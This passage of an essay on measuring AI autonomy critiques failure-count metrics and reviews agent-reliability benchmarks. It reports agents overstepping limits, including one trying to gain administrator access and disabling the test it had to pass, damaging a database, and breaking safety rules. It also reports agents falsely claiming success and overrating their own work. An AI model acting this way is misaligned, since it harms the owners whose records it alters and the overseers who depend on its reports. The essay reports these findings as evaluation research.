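Removing the 1% of tasks on which System F's success probability is below 1% moves it from the Limited Level to the Autonomous Level, without any change to the system itself. Its mean failure count drops from infinity to about 3.7, with a variance of about 174, while its accuracy rises only from 50% to 50.5%.

Adding a single task can make a model's mean failure count infinite. Llama 3 70B Instruct solved every GSM8K problem that Brown and colleagues gave it except one, which it failed 10,000 times. The answer key for that problem was wrong. If the model would never have given the key's wrong answer, this error alone made its mean infinite.

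The public data cover the other 127 problems. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) reports that the model's success rate was 0.13% on the hardest of these and above 20% on all the rest. The hardest problem therefore adds about six failures to the average over all 127, more than the other 126 combined.

Faulty tests can also make tasks look harder than they are. Brown and colleagues took 122 competitive programming problems and ran each problem's tests on solutions that the benchmark lists as correct. For 35 problems, the tests rejected at least one of these solutions. On some of these problems, a model could pass only if its correct program also happened to produce the particular output the tests required.

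Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark design helps produce the power laws, because designers deliberately include tasks of varying difficulty. They also suspect selection bias, because a neat power law attracts more interest than a messy curve. If they are right about benchmark design, b partly measures the designers' choices.

Some tasks are nearly impossible because an attempt has to get several things right at once. *MOOSE-Star* (2026), on training models for scientific discovery, describes answers with several parts, where one unlikely part can bring the chance of success close to zero. If an answer had two independent parts, each with a 1% chance of being right, one attempt in 10,000 would succeed on average. Repeated sampling failed to solve many of the paper's test cases at any practical budget.

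The same derivation casts doubt on the Survival Game's use of reference answers. The paper assumes, without verification by its own account, that the number of failures before a particular answer is proportional to the number before any correct answer, so that both have the same decay rate. Suppose that a system has a 50% chance of a correct answer on every task, but the share of its correct answers that match the reference varies evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks. Its chance of matching the reference then varies evenly from 0 to 50%. Counting failures against the references would put the system at the Limited Level, even though its true failure count has a mean of 1 and is at the Autonomous Level.

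An infinite mean also depends on the system having to finish each task before starting another. Meir and colleagues tried a different rule, under which the system attempts each task once and returns to the failures in the next round. With an endless supply of new tasks, the average number of attempts per solved task is one divided by the accuracy. System F would need two attempts per solved task, System G about 1.01, and System E 20. On SWE-bench Lite, this rule solved as many issues as finishing each one in turn, with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts. An owner who can leave hard tasks until later may therefore care more about accuracy than about the level, but someone who must complete a particular task doesn't have this option.

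### Stopping after a fixed number of attempts

Evaluators can't run a test forever, so they cap the number of attempts. If the cap is 100 and a task remains unsolved, the evaluator knows only that X is at least 100. Statisticians call such an observation censored.

Leaving out the unsolved tasks would make System G look perfect, because it never fails on the tasks it solves. Counting each unsolved task as exactly as many failures as the cap allows gives these averages:

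| Cap on attempts | System E | System F | System G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.6 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 18.9 | 4.2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 19.0 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 19.0 | 8.8 | 100 |

System E's average settles at 19. System F's average grows by about 2.3 with each tenfold increase in the cap and never settles, so its mean is infinite, but it exceeds System E's only at a cap of about 270 million attempts. System F therefore fails less often on any realistic budget.

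Fertility researchers face the same problem when they estimate how long couples take to conceive. *Fecundability and Sterility by Age* follows couples for up to 60 months, and one of its models assumes that some women have no chance of conceiving while the monthly chance varies among the rest. A short record can't separate a very small chance from none. For AI systems, that difference determines whether the mean number of failures is finite. Llama 3 70B Instruct never solved 87 of 140 competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each, which is still compatible with a success probability of up to about 0.03% per attempt.

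### Why more data may not help

Removing the cap wouldn't be enough to show that a mean is finite. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that without further assumptions, a sample can't support useful conclusions about a mean. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) explains that a small probability of an extreme value can change the mean greatly while hardly affecting any finite sample. *A More Robust t-Test* (2020) adds that the result holds for samples of any size, even assuming that the mean, the variance and all higher moments exist.

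Suppose one task in a million is impossible for System E. Its mean number of failures is then infinite, but a random sample of 10,000 tasks would contain no impossible task 99% of the time. The sample's mean and variance are always finite. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) explains that the only sign of an infinite moment is an average that fails to settle as the data grow.

*Testing Finite Moment Conditions for the Consistency and the Root-N Asymptotic Normality* (2020) gives a formal test of whether a moment is finite. The test assumes that a single parameter describes the tail.

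Adding more tasks doesn't help if the number of attempts at each one stays the same. System H succeeds 21.1% of the time on half its tasks and 78.9% of the time on the other half. With three attempts per task, it gets zero, one, two or three successes equally often, and so does System F. An evaluator could run a billion tasks this way and still be unable to tell the two systems apart. Yet System F has an infinite mean failure count, while System H has a mean of 2 and a variance of 12, and reaches the Autonomous Level.

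Singh and Singh prove this for any fixed number of attempts, n. The counts determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, and generally nothing more. Singh and Singh construct a second system that matches System F exactly at 64 attempts per task, even though one has a power-law tail and the other an exponential one.

They also measured how much this matters in practice, using data from Brown and colleagues. After 1,000 attempts, Llama 3 70B Instruct still fails on about 3.1% of MATH problems. Knowing only the exact distribution of successes in 16 attempts per problem would narrow that figure to between 0.003% and 7.6%. With 64 attempts, the range is 3.08% to 3.19%. More attempts per task can therefore give a good forecast of the failure rate after a stated number of retries, but they still don't reveal the exponent of the tail.

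With too few attempts, a forecast needs a model of how difficulty varies between problems. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) use a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and make most of their attempts on the hardest problems. Across three datasets, their forecasts were closer to the results of 10,000 attempts than those of earlier methods. But when Singh and Singh fitted a beta distribution to the GSM8K data, it understated the failures remaining after 1,000 attempts by a factor of more than 85, because the smooth curve could not represent one problem that was much harder than the others.

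Kazdan and colleagues also explain how a straight line fitted to early attempts can mislead. Suppose the share of tasks unsolved after k attempts is k⁻²·⁵ plus 0.0001 × k⁻⁰·⁵. Up to about 100 attempts, the first term is larger and the system seems to be at the Autonomous Level. Beyond that, the second term is larger, and it makes the true mean number of failures infinite. A fit that stops at 100 failures, like those behind the Survival Game's language results, would miss the change.

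### When attempts affect one another

All of these calculations assume independent attempts. A system that always gives the same answer to the same question either succeeds at once or fails forever, so its mean failure count is infinite unless its accuracy is 100%. Developers can often make a language model vary its answers by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Changing this setting can therefore change the model's level.

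A ranking has the opposite effect because it lists each wrong answer only once. Someone guessing a digit at random, and forgetting each guess, would fail nine times on average before hitting the right one. Going through the ten digits in random order without repeats would reduce that average to 4.5.

Systems that learn from failure can do better still. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of success on its first attempt, and the chance doubles after each failure. It can fail at most seven times. A system with the same single-shot accuracy but independent attempts would fail 99 times on average before succeeding. The studies of repeated sampling provide little evidence about this case, because Brown and colleagues kept all attempts separate and Kazdan and colleagues excluded methods that use earlier failures.

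A model doesn't always do better when it can see its earlier attempts. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) cites evidence that models explore less when they make attempts in sequence than when they make them independently, which partly explains why sequential attempts did worse in some experiments. In preliminary experiments by Meir and colleagues, the model did better on tasks it had failed when it started afresh than when it was shown its previous wrong answer.

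A system that gets worse after each failure can produce a heavy tail even if all its tasks are equally hard. System F's chance of succeeding on the next attempt after x failures is 1/(x + 2), because the tasks that remain are increasingly the hard ones. A second system could start every task with a 50% chance of success that falls to a third after one failure, a quarter after two, and so on, because its earlier mistakes interfere with later attempts. The two systems would have the same distribution of failure counts. An evaluator could tell them apart by clearing the record of earlier attempts and starting the same tasks again. System F would struggle with the same tasks as before, while the second system would again have a 50% chance on every task.

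## Why few failures is not the same as unsupervised operation

If an evaluator could measure a system's failure count exactly, the case for treating a low count as a sign of autonomy would be that every failed attempt takes time and money, and some do damage. A system with an infinite mean failure count could spend its owner's entire budget on a single task unless somebody stepped in. *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* makes much the same argument for its Autonomous Level. On this view, a low failure count is necessary for a system to work alone, though it may not be enough.

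Even that claim is too strong, because an automatic spending limit can intervene as well as a person can, and the argument holds only if the system has to finish every task it starts.

### Stopping and asking for help

Suppose an agent that processes invoices gets 95% of them right at the first attempt, notices that it can't make sense of the other 5%, and leaves those for a clerk. The clerk has some work to do but doesn't have to watch the agent. The Survival Game, however, requires a subject to keep trying until it succeeds. This agent would never succeed on the 5%, so its mean failure count would be infinite, which would put it at the Limited Level. A low failure count is therefore necessary for unsupervised operation only if a system can't hand tasks over to anyone.

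An agent like this has to know when not to act, and recent agents are much worse at recognizing that than at recognizing when they should act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but refuse or ask about the other because of a single change, such as a contradictory instruction or a broken tool. On average, 17 models made the right choice 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% when they should have held back. In one case, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

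Success at a task was slightly negatively correlated with stopping on the paired task that should not be carried out. Gemini 3 Flash made the right choice on 91.7% of the tasks it should have carried out, but on only 43.6% of those where it should have stopped. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 76.5% and 79.0%. A benchmark with only tasks to complete would have ranked Gemini 3 Flash higher, although Claude Opus 4.7 was much more likely to stop when it should have.

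Agents also have trouble asking for help. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues added three to five gaps, ambiguities or contradictions to each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agents could resolve these by asking a simulated colleague the right questions. With all the information up front, four models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to work out what to ask, they solved 4% to 24%. A failure count treats a lucky guess the same as a sensible question, which Trinh and colleagues point out is also true of ordinary benchmarks.

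By Feng and colleagues' definition, an agent that often has to consult its user is less autonomous. But if it doesn't ask when it should, somebody has to watch it.

### Who decides that an attempt has succeeded

A trial in the Survival Game ends when a verifier outside the system recognises the right answer. If the verifier is a person, that person is supervising. With an automatic verifier, nobody has to be present, so a mathematician could reasonably leave a theorem-proving system running overnight with a proof checker. But the system still depends on the checker, and the two can work unsupervised only if the checker is good enough.

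Let p be the chance that an attempt is right. Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer, but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. If the system retries until the verifier accepts an answer, that answer is right with probability p / (p + (1 − p)f). System E from the previous section succeeds on 5% of its attempts, so if f is also 5%, only about 51% of its accepted answers would be right. An evaluator who trusted this verifier would record an average of 9.3 failures instead of 19. Accepting wrong answers therefore makes a system look better on this measure, and a verifier that accepted everything would record zero failures for every system.

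*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found such a ceiling for programs that a model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. Some wrong programs pass, and more retries can't correct for that. Weaker models tended to produce more of these false passes, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicated the link between accuracy and false passes. Brown and colleagues found a similar gap in mathematics. With more attempts, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose above 95%, but the usual methods for picking the right answer stopped improving before 100 attempts.

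Verifiers also reject correct work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the verifiers of its own benchmark. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. The researchers had initially blamed the model in all but one case.

### Agents that check their own work

When nobody supplies a verifier, the agent has to judge its own work. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, tested how well ten agents do this on 89 command-line tasks, with three runs of each. They located the first complete solution in each run, replayed the agent's commands up to that point, and ran the official tests on the result. They then compared the outcome with what the agent had concluded from its own checks.

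The agents almost always checked their work. When they reported an error, they were right 93% of the time, but they caught only 61% of the wrong solutions. A solution that passed the agent's own checks was correct 52% of the time. Checking still helped a good deal, as accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the end of the run.

The four agents with the highest final accuracy caught between 49% and 58% of their own errors, while the other six caught between 63% and 72%. So an owner can't assume that an agent that fails less often is also better at noticing when it has failed. Perhaps better agents make mistakes that are harder to spot.

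Agents are also overconfident when they estimate their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a second agent built on the same model reviewed finished work on 100 programming tasks and estimated the probability that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, when 35% of the work was correct, and Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 77%, when 22% was correct. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates, but GPT-5.2-Codex's fell about equally for correct and incorrect work, so they were no better for distinguishing the two.

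The results for robots are similar. In *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code claimed to have finished in 82% of its failed attempts, and Codex in 71%. Failures were often visible, since a fresh judge that saw the final images detected about 70% of Claude Code's. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) found that eight models generally overestimated how much of a task they had completed, even after they had stopped working on it.

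A separate judge helps only if it can check what success depends on. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), agents in long-running loops mistook stagnation for progress about half the time when they relied on their own verdict. A separate judge never made this mistake when the requirements were visible in the output, such as whether a web page had an email form, but it did so 44% of the time when success depended on a hidden measure. These figures come from only three repetitions of each condition.

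### Failures that do damage

A failure count gives every failure equal weight. Suppose one agent writes 20 bad drafts before each good one, at ten cents per draft, so its failures cost $2 per task. Another agent fails once in 1,000 tasks, but that failure deletes records worth $50,000, an average loss of $50 per task. An owner would need to know what kind of failures to expect as well as how many. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes grading an agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them, whether they affect other people, and whether they give somebody new access.

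Damage can also occur in runs that count as successes. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave agents tasks in a simulated company database and compared the whole database before and after each run. In the main task, agents were supposed to stop at a change that needed a board's approval. Three models set aside for the final test did damage in 20 runs of this task, and the benchmark's ordinary checker scored 18 of those runs as successes because it checked only two fields. With that checker as the verifier, the failure count for each of the 18 would be zero.

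The damage was also intermittent. Claude Opus 4.6 caused it in 5 of 32 runs, so a single run would show no damage 84% of the time. Khurdi designed the tasks to make damage fairly common, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary work. But *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a separate analysis of web agents in which nearly 40% of successful tasks involved breaking the policy the agents had to follow.

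### When persistence is the wrong response

Sometimes an agent can succeed only by doing something it has no authority to do. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) blocked solvable software repairs in ways that only outside help could fix, for example by making the source files read-only. In 98.6% of these runs, the agents gathered enough evidence to show that they were stuck, typically after about eight steps. Yet a third of the runs continued to the 80-step limit or otherwise had to be cut off. In one of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash tried to gain administrator access and disabled the test it was supposed to pass.

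If a break-in like this worked, the agent could complete the repair after a finite number of failures. An agent that reported the problem and stopped would never complete it, so its failure count would be infinite. On blocked tasks, an agent that breaks in therefore scores better on this measure than one that reports the problem and stops.

As a simple remedy, Chen and colleagues gave the agents a tool for handing a task over to a human, which made clear that not finishing was acceptable. The share of runs that had to be cut off fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Unsafe requests also became rarer, although the agents gave up on a few tasks they could have completed. This change made the agents safer to leave unsupervised, but it would not have lowered their failure counts.

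### Reliable machines and autonomous ones

A pocket calculator gets every sum right the first time, so its failure count is always zero. That puts it at the Autonomous Level, but it does nothing until somebody presses a key. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a complaint by philosophers that calling machines "autonomous" confuses autonomy with automaticity, although it also calls the boundary between them fluid.

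The opposite case is an agent that answers a company's emails overnight while everyone is asleep, and gets a third of them wrong. It is working unsupervised, even if letting it do so is unwise. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) holds that an agent's abilities inform what it is allowed to do but don't determine it.

Some definitions of autonomy require more than either machine has. In all of these tests, somebody else chooses the goal and the task. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls choosing the means to a given goal "weak autonomy" and the ability to set one's own goals "strong autonomy". *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) counts an agent as autonomous only if nobody retains authority over its goals, so it classes an agent whose owner can still overrule it as a delegate, no matter how well the agent manages by itself.

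An owner who wants to leave the invoice agent alone doesn't need it to choose its own goals, so weak autonomy is enough. But the real tasks people assign contain gaps and mistakes, and a failure count from carefully specified tasks doesn't show whether an agent would notice them.

### Choosing a measure for each claim

An evaluator who uses the failure count to show that a system eventually finds an answer should also report how often the verifier accepts wrong answers. If the evaluator uses pass^k to show that the system succeeds every time, a run that reaches the goal but does damage on the way should count as a failure. Khurdi reports the chance of getting through k runs without damage separately, as safe^k.

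To judge whether a system can work unsupervised, it is more useful to know how often it fails but reports success than how often it fails overall. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 25 simulated robot tasks, with three attempts at each. A hidden verifier judged the results, and the agents were not told its verdicts. The table shows the three strongest combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools.

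| Outcome (out of 75 attempts) | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, reference harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Failed and said so | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Failed at a time or action limit, with no report | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Failed but claimed success | 3 | 13 | 11 |

GPT-6 Astra failed in 27% of its attempts but wrongly claimed success in only 4%. An owner who read its reports would have learned of most of its failures without watching it work. Claude Opus 5 failed about twice as often but made roughly four times as many false claims. These numbers are small, and they don't measure how much damage each failure did. An honest report is little help if the robot has already broken something irreplaceable.

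## Experiments that run the same task many times

A real agent may fail the same tasks every time, like System A, or it may fail any task on any given run, like System B. To tell which, an evaluator has to give the agent each task several times and restore the starting conditions between runs. *τ-bench* established this method in 2024. Its customer-service agent must follow a written policy while talking to a simulated customer and updating a database. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state.

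### Estimating pass^k from ten runs

The two ways of estimating pass^k can give very different estimates when k is close to the number of runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs of one task, and an evaluator wants to estimate the chance that eight runs would all succeed. The *τ-bench* formula, C(c,k)/C(n,k), gives 1/45, or 2.2%, because there is one way to choose eight runs from the eight successes and 45 ways to choose eight from all ten. The simpler formula, (c/n)ᵏ, gives 0.8⁸, or 16.8%.

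Both formulas assume independent runs with the same chance of success, but the simpler one also treats the observed 80% as the agent's true success rate. Its estimates are too high on average because a lucky set of runs raises the eighth power by more than an unlucky set lowers it. For an agent whose true rate is 80%, the estimates would average 28.7% over many sets of ten runs, when the correct value is 16.8%.

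The *τ-bench* formula gives 0% after seven or fewer successes, 2.2% after eight, 20% after nine and 100% after ten. These values are correct only on average, so an evaluator should use their average over many tasks and ignore the value for any single task.

### Twenty runs of 507 business tasks

Of these experiments, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) repeats each task the most times. It tests 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, adding a driver to an insurance policy or giving an employee access to an application. Each model attempts each task 20 times in a test environment called Thinkingbox. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the records, and a program compares the final records with the one correct end state. An attempt fails if the agent omits a change, makes a wrong one or makes an extra one.

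Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* illustrates the reason for checking the records. An agent tells a hotel guest that it has added a request for a quiet room, but the field in the booking is still empty. Anyone who read only the conversation would count this as a success. (The reverse mistake usually goes unpunished. On 477 of the 507 tasks, an agent that makes the right change and then describes it wrongly still passes.)

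Claude Opus 5 had the highest single-shot accuracy, 66.50%, and its pass^20 was 47.53%. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 57.37% and 17.60%. The two pass^20 figures don't seem to come from the same formula. Li and colleagues chose (c/n)ᵏ because the *τ-bench* formula gives zero to every task with fewer than k successes, which makes it hard to tell weak models apart. With 20 runs and k = 20, the *τ-bench* formula gives the share of tasks that a model passed every time. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 tasks every time, or 47.53%, which matches its published pass^20. Kimi-K3 passed 68 every time, or 13.4%, so the gap between the models is wider by that formula than in the published figures.

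Most of Claude Opus 5's failures come from particular tasks rather than from chance variation between attempts. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every attempt at each of the 507 tasks, it would have passed all 20 attempts at a given task with probability 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%, and probably wouldn't have done so on any task. If it had always passed some tasks and always failed the others, its pass^20 (the share of tasks passed on all 20 attempts) would have been 66.5%, the same as its accuracy. Its actual pass^20 is much closer to 66.5% than to zero.

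The number of tasks that each model passed always, sometimes or never shows this more directly:

| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot accuracy | 66.5% | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 runs | 241 | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks passed in some runs | 160 | 129 | 408 |
| Tasks passed in no run | 106 | 147 | 31 |
| Share of failed attempts that fell on tasks it never passed | 62% | 70% | 14% |

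GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same accuracy but fail in very different ways. GPT-6 Astra is fairly close to System A, and giving a person the tasks it never passes would remove most of its failures. Kimi-K3 is more like System B. It passed 476 tasks at least once, more than any of the other 17 models, but on 408 of them its owner couldn't have known in advance whether a given attempt would succeed.

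Someone who could retry without consequences and verify every result perfectly would choose Kimi-K3, but a company's booking system allows neither. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had called a tool that changes records and then ended the conversation normally, so there was no obvious sign of failure. In 43%, the final records contained an extra change that shouldn't have been there. Kimi-K3 could start each of its 20 attempts at a task afresh only because the researchers discarded the results of the previous attempt.

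The attempts differed slightly because the language model playing the customer worded its answers differently each time. Two other models checked a sample of its messages and flagged 6.3% for making claims that neither its instructions nor the conversation supported. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they looked at. The simulated customer may therefore have caused a few of the failures, though probably not enough to change the overall pattern.

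### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University studied whether agents had become more dependable as they became more accurate. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. One was GAIA, whose 165 questions require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other was 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*. An earlier review had found errors in the remaining 24.

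The researchers ran each task five times. They set the temperature to zero for models that allowed it, so that differences between runs would come from sources such as rounding errors and server load instead of random word choice. They then changed the conditions by rewording the instructions, making tools fail and altering the format of the data. Their twelve metrics cover four dimensions:

| Dimension | What the researchers measured | What they found |
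|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | whether outcomes, kinds of action, order of actions and costs stay the same across runs | outcomes still vary considerably; agents choose similar actions but in a different order |
| Robustness (3) | how much accuracy survives tool faults, new data formats and reworded instructions | most models cope with faults and new formats, but many are sensitive to rewording |
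| Predictability (3) | whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results | average confidence has become more realistic, but it often fails to separate successes from failures |
| Safety (2) | how often agents break rules, and how serious the violations are | the newest models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

The overall score averages the first three dimensions. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of model releases, the overall score rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

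Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. For outcome consistency, their formula could also explain the result. It gives a perfect score for a task the agent always fails, as with System A's two impossible tasks. An agent with a 5% chance of success on every task scores 0.81, well above System B's 0.36, so a weak model can look consistent because it usually fails. Pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only successes.

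Five runs per task also make unreliable agents look slightly better than they are. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but its score from five runs would average 0.2.

When the researchers compared all 50 airline tasks with the 26 that had no errors, agents were more accurate on the error-free set and their confidence was more realistic, but their consistency didn't reliably improve. That makes sense, because an agent that always gives the right answer to a task with a wrong answer key is marked wrong every time, and the formula counts this as perfect consistency.

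In an appendix, the researchers answer two objections to measuring reliability separately. One is that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent with 100% accuracy is also perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from this on realistic tasks, and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 do. The researchers also expect agents to remain far from perfect accuracy because people keep designing harder benchmarks. This argument is weaker, because a hotel that only needs an agent to change bookings will not care that it struggles with a harder benchmark. On a narrow enough job, high accuracy might make a separate reliability measure unnecessary.

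The other objection is that people don't always want reliability in this sense. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but not useful. The researchers accept this and let users choose which metrics matter for their purpose. That seems right, but it means the overall score isn't a general grade.

Rabanser and colleagues also recommend requiring more reliability from agents with more autonomy. They argue that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect. Their recommendation reverses the reasoning of the Survival Game, in which Zhan and colleagues conclude from a low failure count that a system can do without supervision. Rabanser and colleagues start with the autonomy somebody wants to grant an agent and ask how reliable it must be to justify that. They also warn against treating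 good reliability scores as sufficient for deployment.

### Why a computer-use agent fails the second time

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that look at a screen and operate the mouse and keyboard, using OSWorld, a set of tasks in real desktop programs. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. The researchers then tested several explanations for the difference.

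Randomness in the model is the obvious possible explanation for results that vary between runs. The researchers removed it for three smaller models by setting the temperature to zero and running the software so that the same input always gave the same output. Pass^3 rose for two models, from 12.5% to 18.0% and from 15.2% to 20.5%, and fell for the third, from 22.2% to 16.6%. All three still passed noticeably fewer tasks in three runs out of three than in a single run. Since these models always responded to the same screen in the same way, small differences in the computer's behaviour presumably changed the screen enough to make them act differently. Giving each agent a fixed plan to reuse in every run didn't consistently help either.

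The researchers tested other explanations on three stronger models. The table gives pass^3:

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop between runs | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries after being told only of the failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
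| Up to five retries with an explanation of what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Clearer instructions helped all three models. The original wording often had more than one reasonable reading, but the marking program accepted only one, so an agent could pass on one attempt and fail on the next depending on which reading it chose. Some of the apparent unreliability is therefore a fault in the instructions. However, the researchers could refer to the marking program when they wrote the clearer versions, and ordinary users don't have one.

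The condition in the fourth row is the closest to the Survival Game, because the agent tries, learns that it has failed and tries again. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one attempt with clear instructions did slightly better than retrying. Retrying raised GPT-5's success rate on a single run only from 57.6% to 64.5%, even though ten separate runs had solved about 78% of the tasks at least once. Perhaps an agent that has misread a task tends to misread it again.

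Retrying worked best when a simulated user, who knew what the marking program required, explained each failure to the agent. That is a form of supervision, so the best results in the table are weak evidence of how the agents would do alone.

### Making the same wrong decision every time

Repeated runs can only test the decisions that the tasks contain, and few benchmarks contain a decision about whether to stop. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has 97 tasks based on industrial quality control, a field with explicit rules about when an analysis may go ahead. For example, if a measuring gauge accounts for more than 30% of the variation in the data, an engineer shouldn't use its measurements to investigate where the rest of the variation comes from. The agent has to run this check itself. Many of the tasks come in matched versions that differ only in the data, so the check passes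 in one and fails in another.

Across 13 models, agents made the right choice at 92% of the matched decisions where they should have continued, but at only 19% of those where they should have stopped or changed course. They often chose wrongly even when they had the information they needed. At 272 of the decisions where they should have stopped or changed course, the agents had correctly reported the result of the check, but they still took the wrong route in 201 of them.

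The 19% figure is harsh because the scoring program counts any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Peng and colleagues also had certified experts read a sample of the reports. They estimate from the experts' verdicts that agents acted on invalid evidence at 47% of the decisions where they should not have continued, with an uncertainty range of 31% to 61%. By the experts' standard, the difference between the two kinds of decision is 25 percentage points instead of 73.

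Each model attempted every task three times. The models completed between 23% and 37% of tasks at least once (pass@3) and between 10% and 29% all three times (pass^3). For 18 of the tasks, the right response to a failed check was to switch to another analysis. Eleven of the 13 models failed every one of these tasks at least once. A single run would have been enough to reveal the problem, because on their first attempts the models succeeded in 6 of 234 cases, and in 216 they went ahead with a calculation that the failed check had ruled out.

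Peng and colleagues also tried telling the agents that a justified stop would count as finishing the task. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% on decisions where it should not have continued, but fell from 82% to 67% on decisions where it should have. The other 12 models remained below 50% on decisions where they should not have continued.

The failure rates may not hold for other kinds of work. On 16 genetics tasks with the same design, three OpenAI models made 62 of 72 stopping decisions correctly when the instructions explained what a failed check meant. The subject, the instructions and the position of the decisions all differed from the industrial tasks, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. When the researchers removed the explanation from the genetics tasks and kept only the numerical thresholds, correct first attempts fell from 20 of 24 to 17.

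### Everyday tasks in five harnesses

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has 100 everyday tasks, designed from patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. A typical task comes with nearly 200 files, and some workspaces include outdated records or phishing emails. The researchers ran 19 models at three effort settings in up to five harnesses, with three attempts at each task in each combination, or 84,600 in total. To pass, an agent had to meet every correctness and safety requirement. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, at 62.5%.

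*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 75.1% of the tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% in all three. If all the tasks had been equally hard, these figures would have been about 95% and 24%, so its failures are concentrated on particular tasks here too.

Some of the remaining variation may come from the verifier. A language model graded 90 of the 100 tasks, and Koc acknowledges that it judged each run only once, so two identical answers might have received different grades. Evaluators can't tell how much of the gap between pass@3 and pass^3 comes from the agent unless they grade some of the same answers twice.

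The grading rules affect the failure count even more than the judge does. In one task, the agent had to recommend a restaurant that suited a group's budget, diets and travel plans. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed solely because the answer didn't name the files that supported it. Someone who just wants dinner would count almost all the attempts as successes, but an accountant with a similar question about receipts might insist on the sources. Grading only the choice of restaurant would reduce the number of failures from 626 to 18.

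Leaving out the safety requirements would also have improved the results. An earlier version of the study covered 53,100 attempts by 12 models. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports that 26,151 of these attempts met the correctness requirements, but 2,589 of those broke a safety rule. An evaluator who checked only correctness would have counted those 2,589 attempts, about one in ten of the correct ones, as successes.

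Koc and colleagues found that the model usually mattered much more than the harness. The median spread was 47.9 percentage points between models and 8.3 between harnesses. Among the five best models, though, the harness mattered slightly more, with a spread of 9.6 points between harnesses and 7.9 between models. One weaker model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, passed 35.4% of its attempts in Claude Code and 19.6% in Codex. A failure count therefore describes a model in a particular harness, and an owner who changes the harness needs a new count.

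### What a sandbox holds fixed

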